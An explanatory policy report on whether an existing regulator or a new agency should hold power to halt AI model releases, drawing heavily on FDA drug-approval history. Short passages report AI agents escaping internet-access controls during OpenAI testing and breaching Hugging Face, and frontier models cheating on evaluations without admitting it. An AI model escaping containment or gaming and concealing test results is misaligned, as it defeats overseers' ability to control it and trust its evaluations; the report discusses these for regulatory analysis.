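# Who should hold the power to halt AI model releases: an existing regulator or a new AI agency

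## What a power to halt model releases is, and what its holder needs

A release-halt power is the legal authority to stop a company from releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to make it withdraw one after release. Governments have held comparable powers over medicines, aircraft and chemical plants for decades, but they hold few over AI models. The subject became urgent in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to force the AI company Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline. Several bills in Congress would now create a power specifically for halting releases.

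The power to halt model releases could go to an existing regulator or a new AI agency. An existing regulator is an agency or department that already has a legal mission, staff and powers, and would take on AI models as an added task. Congress or another legislature would create a new agency mainly to oversee AI, either free-standing or inside a department. Both would deal chiefly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them.

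In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop anything in only seven. He also studied some 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where the harm was informational or economic, as with deepfakes and fraud, what was missing was mostly legal authority. This last finding is rough, because two language models did the first-pass coding and their answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60 percent of cases.

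### Four forms of halt

The forms differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it. If the regulator doesn't act, the model stays off the market, so the developer has to produce the evidence for approval, and the developer and its would-be customers lose out with every day of delay.

A power to impose temporary holds reverses the default, so the activity goes ahead unless the agency steps in. US drug law has a long-used version, the clinical hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.42 Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines it as an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the sponsor of a drug trial to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*, the agency tries to resolve the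 problem with the sponsor before it imposes a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. A hold can be lifted, whereas termination, under the eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination* (2026), requires the sponsor to end all its studies of the drug under that application and recall what remains of it.

An emergency order takes effect immediately, before any full hearing. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred US airlines from flying the aircraft and closed US airspace to it, except to let planes already in the air land. The FAA acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Perez explains that such orders need no prior court approval and that judges review them afterwards.

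The fourth form is withdrawal after release, in which the regulator orders a product off the market because of something it has learned since. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies directly to such models. A recall can also leave the product in use. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023, the remedy was an over-the-air software update, and the cars stayed on the road. A regulator could similarly recall a model by requiring stronger safeguards.

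A regulator probably needs more than one of these powers. An agency that can only approve releases can't act on a danger that appears a month after launch, and one that can only issue emergency orders may not learn about a model until the public does.

### What counts as a release, and what a halt misses

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as capturing what the model has learned. Releases differ in who receives the weights.

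With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and users send requests over the internet. A regulator can easily halt this kind of release, because one company can cut off every user. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a government can therefore take such a model away from customers by administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy in the contract.

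A limited preview is hosted access for a small group of chosen users. In 2026 Anthropic used both a limited preview and a public release. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A regulator can stop the public stage of such a release and let the preview continue.

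A release counts as open-weight if the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, even if the training data and code stay private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A host can monitor or limit use, revoke a user's access, update safeguards or shut the model down, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of these controls works on a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can remove the safety mechanisms, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts can roll out a fix to every user of a closed model, whereas developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone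 will install one.

An order issued after open weights are published can still make the developer and the large download sites take the files down. This may slow the spread, but it cannot remove copies on private machines, so only required approval or a hold before publication can fully halt the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the developer's side, arguing that every check before release matters more because release cannot be undone.

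Open models also limit what a halt on a closed one can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, halting a closed model delays access to similar capabilities by months, unless the regulator can also halt the next comparable open model, whose developer may be in another country.

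Some harm happens before any release. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. A regulator with power only over releases would have had nothing to halt. Preventing such a case takes authority over testing and development, which at least one of the bills in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would add.

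### Four points of comparison

The holder first needs the expertise to judge dangers that in most cases have not yet hurt anyone. It needs staff who can run and interpret tests, and access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off. An AI model, unlike a drug, can also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem other regulators mostly don't face. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that every frontier model it examined tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it. An examiner who takes scores at face value can therefore badly misjudge a model. The institute's closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, so its access depends on the companies' consent.

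Political independence protects a regulator's decisions from direction by the president or ministers. Congress used to secure it by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court exempted the Federal Reserve the same day because of its "distinct historical tradition", an argument a new AI agency could hardly make. Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, but the Research Service warns that such rules may prevent an agency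 from acting quickly, or at all, which would be a serious problem for a body that must issue emergency orders. The ruling removes much of the advantage that a free-standing AI commission would once have had over a department.

Industry independence means not relying on the regulated companies for money, staff or information. Independent information is hard to get with AI because the developer often knows far more than anyone outside. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it confined them to the events of July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own timeline runs from May 12 to July 19. Money can also raise doubts about a government department's independence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports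 that House Democrats have opened an investigation into whether holdings in the chipmaker Nvidia associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. Opening an investigation does not establish that they did, but a regulator that halts products worth billions will face the same question about every official involved.

Stopping a product and clearing it to return can take very different amounts of time. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the European regulator did so on March 12 and the FAA on March 13. The FAA didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020, about twenty months later, because the aircraft needed new software, pilots needed new training and the agency had to check both. A hosted AI model can be taken offline in hours, but how long it stays offline depends on whether anyone has decided beforehand what the developer must prove.

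Courts can check the power to halt through judicial review, in which they examine an agency's decision, usually after it takes effect, and can set it aside. A court can block one halt for poor reasoning and still leave the agency able to order another, as happened after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal district court issued an injunction suspending the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction had covered only the first order.

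### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule ties most of these requirements together. A halt is worth its cost when

p × H > c × T

where H is the size of a harm, p is the chance of a harm of that size that the halt would avert, c is what the halt costs per day and T is its length in days. The left side is the harm avoided, weighted by its probability. The right side is the bill.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 2 percent, H is $1 billion and c is $1 million a day. The figure for H matches a threshold in a House draft bill of June 2026. As described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes such as a cyberattack. Two percent of $1 billion is $20 million, which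 is the cost of a 20-day halt, so a halt saves more than it costs only if it lasts less than 20 days.

How well the holder can estimate p depends on its expertise. If p is 2 percent but the staff can only narrow it to between 0.5 and 8 percent, the break-even point could be anywhere from 5 to 80 days, and the rule gives them almost no guidance.

Lack of independence causes a different problem, because it biases the estimate in one direction. Suppose a fix would take ten days, and halting the release for that long would cost $10 million and avert an expected $20 million in harm. The halt should go ahead. An official who depends on the company's goodwill and puts p at 0.5 percent would calculate that the halt averts only $5 million, and would let the release proceed. An official whose superiors want to punish the company might put p at 8 percent and so justify a 60-day halt, which would cost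 $60 million to avert the same $20 million. Hiring more testing staff will not correct either error if someone above them sets p.

How quickly a reviewer can clear a model sets T, and so determines which halts are justified. A reviewer who needs 60 days should halt a release only when p exceeds 6 percent, while one who needs ten days can do so whenever p exceeds 1 percent. A slow agency must therefore either let through risks that a fast one could justifiably stop or impose halts that do more harm than good. Slowness in stopping a model lowers p, because a halt averts less harm with each day it is delayed. Once open weights have spread, p may be close to zero however dangerous the model is.

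Judicial review affects whether anyone has to justify the numbers in the formula, though the formula has no term for it. In the drilling case, the court in effect objected that the department had applied one value of p to every rig.

The rule is crude in three ways. First, a halt averts harm only if something changes while it lasts, as it did with the 737 MAX. If the model returns unchanged, the halt has only postponed the danger. Second, costs can outlast the halt. Perez reports that after the drilling ban, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A daily cost figure would miss those losses. The third and most serious problem arises when H is very large. People who think a frontier model could kill millions can justify a very long halt with a tiny p, and no current test can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from one in a million. The formula then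 can't settle the argument, and the decision depends heavily on who has the legal authority to guess p.

As of December 2026, the United States has not made that choice. Congress has passed no statute written to halt model releases, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Several bills and drafts are circulating, but WPXI reports that there is no clear consensus on which of their core ideas could become law.

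## How the FDA controls the release of medicines

The FDA has had the power to keep new medicines off the US market since 1938. It approves drugs before sale, and it can suspend trials and withdraw approved drugs. The health secretary, who oversees the agency, can suspend a drug in an emergency. The FDA's methods may not suit AI models, but economists and doctors have argued over their results for half a century, so there are at least rough estimates of the harm caused by the agency's delays and mistakes.

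### How the power arose

Before 1938, the government could act only against medicines already on sale. A lawyer arguing before the Supreme Court in 1973 said that under the older law, officials could seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs and prosecute the sellers, but no agency had to clear a drug before it went on sale.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety to the government before selling a new drug.

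Under the 1938 Act, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period, so an overworked reviewer could approve a drug by doing nothing.

That default nearly let thalidomide through. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined only weeks before. She thought the evidence of safety was thin and told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60-day review period started again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months, and she asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. No one at the agency yet knew that thalidomide caused birth defects.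 In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew it after doctors linked it to babies with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell dropped its US application the following March. The drug had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide.

Kelsey never made a final decision on thalidomide, though people usually say she refused to approve it. She kept asking for data until evidence of the drug's harm arrived from Europe. Her delay didn't keep the drug out of the country altogether, because Merrell could give doctors experimental samples without the FDA's permission. It had given some 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, and the agency later counted 17 affected births in the United States.

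Congress closed both gaps in the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962. The FDA now had to approve a drug explicitly, so a company could no longer sell one just because the agency had not objected. Companies also had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and the health secretary gained an emergency power to suspend approvals. The change with the largest effect, which had little to do with thalidomide, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for tighter drug laws since 1959, mainly because of high prices and useless products, and the scandal brought him the votes.

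### One drug's path to approval

Suppose a company has a new pill for heart failure that has done well in animals. To test it in people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

The FDA objects to a trial by imposing a clinical hold. For a first trial, the main legal grounds are that volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, that the doctors running the trial aren't qualified, that the information given to those doctors is misleading or incomplete, or that the file contains too little information to judge the risk. For later trials, the FDA can also object that the design clearly can't answer the study's question. Because insufficient information is itself a ground for a hold, reviewers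 can impose one without showing that the pill is dangerous. The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply.

If the trial goes ahead, the company tests the pill in three phases. Phase 1 typically gives it to between 20 and 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. Phase 2 gives it to up to a few hundred patients and provides the first real sign of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The phases usually take years in total, and the FDA can impose a hold at any point.

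The company then files a new drug application. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. In early 2026 it refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, objecting to what the control group in one study had received. KIOS's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026) reports that the agency accepted the application days later.

Once the review starts, doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the agency go through the company's data, often down to individual patients, and redo much of the analysis. Inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The agency has promised the industry that it will decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs, which would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. For a new molecule, the clock starts after the 60-day check, so the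 targets are twelve and eight months from submission. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives twelve and eight months as the current median approval times. The targets are not legal limits, and the drug stays off the market if the FDA misses one.

When a drug is hard to evaluate, the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside specialists to question the company and the agency's reviewers in public and then vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, or hold a meeting at all. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although no committee member had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. Under Marty Makary, who ran the agency from March 2025 to May 2026, it removed long-standing warnings from some hormone treatments without the usual committee. KIOS reports that Makary called the committee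 process bureaucratic, slow and often conflicted. Skipping the committee saves months but removes the only stage at which outsiders can see how strong the evidence is before the FDA decides.

At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the pill or sends a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, or ask for a hearing and eventually go to court. Most companies fix the problems, which often have nothing to do with whether the drug works. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, manufacturing faults are a leading cause of these letters, even when the clinical data are strong. The Chamber supports a proposal for companies to meet with the FDA about their factories three to six months before they submit an application. The Chamber lobbies for business, but its complaint is plausible, because a refusal that an early conversation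 could have prevented delays a good drug without protecting anyone.

### Halting a drug after approval

Trials of a few thousand people can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, so reviewers will always approve some dangerous drugs. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian withdrawals, cites a US count by Lasser and colleagues in which 16 of 548 new drugs, or 2.9 percent, later left the market for safety reasons. In Canada the share was 4.2 percent and did not differ between four successive five-year periods, which suggests that two decades of experience had not made reviewers noticeably better at spotting these drugs before approval.

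In most such cases the company removes the drug itself. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Companies have good reason to cooperate, because they face lawsuits if they don't and will need the FDA's approval for their next product. But they can refuse, at least for a while. In July 2025, after patients had died of liver failure, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. Sarepta declined, then agreed three days later. A week later the FDA let it resume shipments for patients who could still walk.

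If a company won't cooperate, the government can use a fast procedure or a slow one. Under the fast procedure, the health secretary may suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary can't legally delegate this power, so the FDA commissioner can't use it.

The known case is phenformin, a diabetes pill. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. When doctors and patients sued to keep the drug, District Judge Corcoran set out the sequence of events in *Memorandum and Order*. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing the drug. On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the secretary to act. The FDA held a public hearing on May 13 and sent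 its analysis to the secretary in June and July. On July 25, 94 days after the petition, he suspended the approvals and gave sellers 90 more days to end general marketing.

The FDA's drug bureau estimated that phenformin killed between four and 60 patients a month. It expected the ordinary withdrawal procedure to take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die. Despite its very wide range, the estimate was enough for a decision because other treatments existed and even 10 deaths were hard to justify. The secretary weighed the harm of waiting against the harm to patients of losing the drug, and considered how likely a full hearing was to end in withdrawal anyway.

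Corcoran rejected the suing doctors' argument that a danger known for months could not be imminent. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, even if there was no sudden crisis. He asked whether the secretary had been "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice meant checking for a rational link between the evidence and the decision, and he did not try to settle the medical dispute. Disagreement among respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary. He also approved the 90-day wind-down and a scheme to keep supplying the few patients who needed the drug, though the statute mentions neither. A regulator that wants a halt to survive in court could learn from the secretary, who won because he had estimates, stated criteria and a written explanation of why a milder step, changing the label, would not work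 in time.

Corcoran noted that no secretary had used the power before phenformin, and none appears to have used it since. In 1984 the Health Research Group tried again, and Secretary Margaret Heckler had to decide whether two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, were imminent hazards. The Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she compared their death rates from blood disorders with the rates in the phenformin decision, found them below the level judged unacceptable there, and asked for new labels instead.

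The power has rarely been used, partly because the threat of it may be enough to make companies withdraw a drug. Using it also requires a politician to take personal responsibility for removing a medicine that some patients want, which few would volunteer to do.

The slow route took two and a half years with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA had approved it in 2011 under accelerated approval, a procedure for serious conditions that accepts early or indirect evidence if the company promises a further trial. In the early trial, of 463 women, about 36 percent of those on the drug and 55 percent of those on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. In the further trial, of about 1,700 women, the rates of birth before 35 weeks were nearly the same, at 11.0 percent on the drug and 11.5 percent on placebo.

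In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw approval. The manufacturer requested a hearing, which was its legal right. The hearing took place in October 2022, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA issued its final order on April 6, 2023. Until then, doctors could still prescribe a drug that the agency's own specialists thought did not work.

Phenformin was killing people and Makena was mainly useless, so the comparison is not quite fair to the FDA. An emergency order against Makena would have been hard to defend when the chief complaint was a lack of benefit. Still, the difference in danger can't by itself explain the gap between 94 days for phenformin and 913 for Makena. Phenformin's manufacturer lost money with every day of argument because the hearing came after the halt, while Makena's manufacturer profited from delay because the hearing came first. In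 December 2022, Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals and let the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before approval.

### What faster review has saved and cost

A drug regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful drug or delaying a useful one. Officials have reason to be too slow, because people hurt by a bad approval can be identified and have lawyers, while patients who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it could have saved them.

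In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the efficacy rule's net effect on patients. He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the rule, then compared that with the actual number. New drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, and he blamed the law for nearly all of the drop. He looked for an offsetting benefit, less money wasted on useless drugs, and found very little. He calculated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their spending on medicines.

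Peltzman's study has no comparison group. Drug discovery may have been slowing anyway, and thalidomide could have made companies more cautious whatever Congress did. In 1978 the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no similar efficacy rule in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. That suggests the amendments damaged innovation, but less than Peltzman thought.

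By the late 1980s, delays in drug approval had become a political problem. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Drug companies were frustrated too, and in 1992 they accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which they would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers and meet deadlines.

Reviews got much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, puts the median review at 26.6 months before the fees, 12.9 months in the next two decades and 9.9 months in the most recent period. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that about 70 percent of new medicines used to reach patients abroad before Americans, and that about 70 percent are now approved first in the United States. Some of this might have happened without the fees, for instance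 because computers made large applications easier to handle. But *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors, reports a quick drop in the median, from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the law.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the extra speed, by allowing earlier sales, was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to producers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, a total of $14 billion to $31 billion. They converted the total into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. They compared this with an "extreme upper bound" of 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted in the first ten years of the fees and later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, the law saved at least two and a half times as many life-years as were lost.

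The study estimated life-years gained by dividing dollar benefits by $100,000, rather than by counting lives saved by particular drugs, so its total treats companies' profits as extra years of life for patients. If only the gain to consumers is counted, the low estimate falls to 70,000 life-years, not far above the upper bound on harm of 56,000. That upper bound also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The faster reviews probably did more good than harm, but the margin could be much smaller than the gap between 140,000 and 56,000.

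The deadlines may also have made drug approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of acquiring a black-box warning, the most serious kind a US drug label can carry. The proposed explanation is that reviewers stop asking questions when they have a deadline to meet.

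The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted some of them, said the agency's own records had errors too, and kept his conclusion. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying three or four could change the result considerably. The uncertainty was large even in the original paper, where the odds of withdrawal could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8 times as high.

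Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question using a richer set of approvals. They again found both the bunching and the higher rate of safety problems, now including less drastic ones such as safety alerts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the new data also had clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounders. They reran the analysis with cleaned data and more controls and disputed the link.

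Confounding is the harder objection to answer. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so those still under review in the final month are likely to be the doubtful ones, which would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. The critics worked for the FDA, whose record was in question, so it is worth checking their calculations, but their employment is not a reason to dismiss them. The bunching of approvals in the final month is the firmest finding here, and whether it harms patients remains open.

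The FDA may soon have a way to relieve deadline pressure. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a proposal that, starting in October 2027, would let the agency extend a goal date once, at its discretion. If last-minute approvals are riskier, an extension is an obvious remedy, provided the industry doesn't come to treat each one as a broken promise.

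### Who pays for the reviewers

The review article *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* reports that the fee for reviewing one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, and by 2025 it was over $4 million. According to figures the FDA published in the early 2020s, industry fees covered just under half of its total budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. By law, these fees must add to money from Congress, not replace it. The same article argues that they still discourage Congress from funding the agency, which is plausible because legislators looking for savings can see that industry is already paying.

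Companies pay the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. "It does not buy yes," a regulatory consultant, Steven Grossman, says in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. An approved drug also brought in an annual fee, but at $144,450 in 2016 that was small compared with the cost of the application. The share of applications that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000. Critics can read that as a sign that the industry had captured the agency, but the share would also rise if companies talked to reviewers earlier and filed better applications. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

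The stronger argument about industry influence is that every five years the FDA negotiates its review deadlines and procedures with the companies that pay its fees. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect, and that everyone regards this law as must-pass because so much of the agency's money depends on it. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) describes itself as a lead industry negotiator of the latest agreement.

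Patient and consumer groups have a much smaller part. They attended seven consultation meetings. At the sixth, in April 2026, they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and access to data for independent researchers, according to FDA minutes. The seventh, on May 20, lasted half an hour, and its stated purpose was to confirm that the negotiations with industry were over. The regulated companies therefore help to write the timetable on which the FDA has to judge them, and if the deadline studies are right, that timetable affects safety. This does not show that the FDA approves bad drugs for money.

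The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027. According to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), the FDA must send Congress the new agreement by January 15, 2027. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose the income that pays many of its reviewers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that this would lengthen reviews and delay treatments, and here its interest probably coincides with that of patients. This reliance on fees also means that anyone who can hold up one bill can threaten the country's drug-approval system.

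### Political control in 2026

The FDA has never had much legal protection from politicians. It sits inside the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at any time, so the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* did not reduce that protection. Its independence came from a strong custom that secretaries and presidents left decisions about individual products to the agency's scientists.

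Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary under President Obama, had already broken the custom in 2011, when she overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her in 2013 and called her decision politically motivated. Courts can therefore correct this kind of interference, but in this case it took sixteen months.

Pressure on the FDA has been far more constant since 2025. In March of that year the department announced plans to cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. It promised to spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers depend on lawyers, librarians and support staff, who were not exempt. WSOC-TV's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs, vaping lobbyists* reports that virtually all of the agency's senior career officials resigned, retired or lost their jobs within a year. That may be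 the most serious loss, because the FDA's authority rests on expertise. New reviewers can learn the rules in months, but they need much longer to learn to recognise a drug that resembles one that went wrong fifteen years ago.

The clearest case of political direction concerns flavoured e-cigarettes, which the FDA also regulates. Vaping executives complained to President Trump that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary was blocking their products. The agency then abruptly authorised the first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes in early May 2026, and Makary resigned on May 12. HealthDay's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Trump Pressure* (2026) reports that Trump had already agreed to a plan to fire him. Makary later told CBS News (*Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*) that the tobacco industry had used its connections to officials to press him for approvals and that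 he refused. That account clearly serves his interests, but other sources familiar with his departure also described friction with the White House over vaping.

FDA officials have also faced pressure to delay products. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then the FDA's second-in-command, told vaccine officials to delay Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which they were widely expected to approve. The agency approved it the next month with restrictions and follow-up requirements that it had not previously imposed. Brenner also helped to run a programme of priority vouchers, which sped up reviews of drugs the administration favoured. CBS News reports that outside legal experts questioned whether the programme met the FDA's own standards. Within about a year, political appointees or their allies appear to have hurried some products to market and held others back, and new scientific evidence does not seem to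 have been the main reason in either case.

Drug companies have disliked the FDA's instability, though they might have welcomed a weaker regulator. WSOC-TV reports that executives value predictable decisions even more than fast ones. BioSpace describes makers of rare-disease treatments who received guidance from one set of officials, saw the next set reverse it, and then saw some of it change again when Makary and his vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, left. A company planning a five-year trial can adapt to a strict rule more easily than to one that changes with the staff.

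The FDA has not had a Senate-confirmed commissioner since May. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and a friend of Donald Trump Jr., took over as acting commissioner. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA chief's resignation widens a leadership gap at the nation's health department* (2026), he was the first person in over 50 years to run the FDA without a degree in medicine or science, and was also a counsellor to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a doctor on the White House staff, but withdrew her nomination in November when Republican support in the Senate wavered. On November 30 the administration made Brenner acting commissioner.

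Acting heads can typically serve for 210 days, and a Senate under Democratic control is unlikely to confirm a Trump nominee soon. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, told CBS News he worried that a series of short-term administrators would be more open to influence from the secretary than a permanent commissioner with time to establish some independence. Brenner's first large task is the user-fee agreement, which must reach Congress within two weeks of the new majority taking its seats.

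## Could the FDA, or an agency modelled on it, judge AI models?

Some people who call for an "FDA for AI" want Congress to give the FDA itself power over AI models. Others want a different agency to copy the FDA's method and keep each powerful model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a policy research group often critical of large technology companies, traces the idea to the lawyer Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an "FDA for algorithms". In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and in May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared model testing with drug approval.

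Giving the job to the FDA would take a new law and a lot of new expertise. Copying its method would be harder, because drug approval depends on trials that predict fairly well how a drug will behave once it is on sale, and nobody can yet reliably predict how an AI model will behave after release.

### The FDA's power over software

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. US law defines a device, roughly, as an article that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and that doesn't work mainly by chemical action. The FDA decides what a product is intended for by looking at the purpose for which the company offers it, mostly as shown by labels, advertising and other claims. An app advertised for spotting skin cancer is therefore a device, while a chatbot that uses the same model but is sold as a general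 assistant normally isn't, even if thousands of people show it photographs of their moles.

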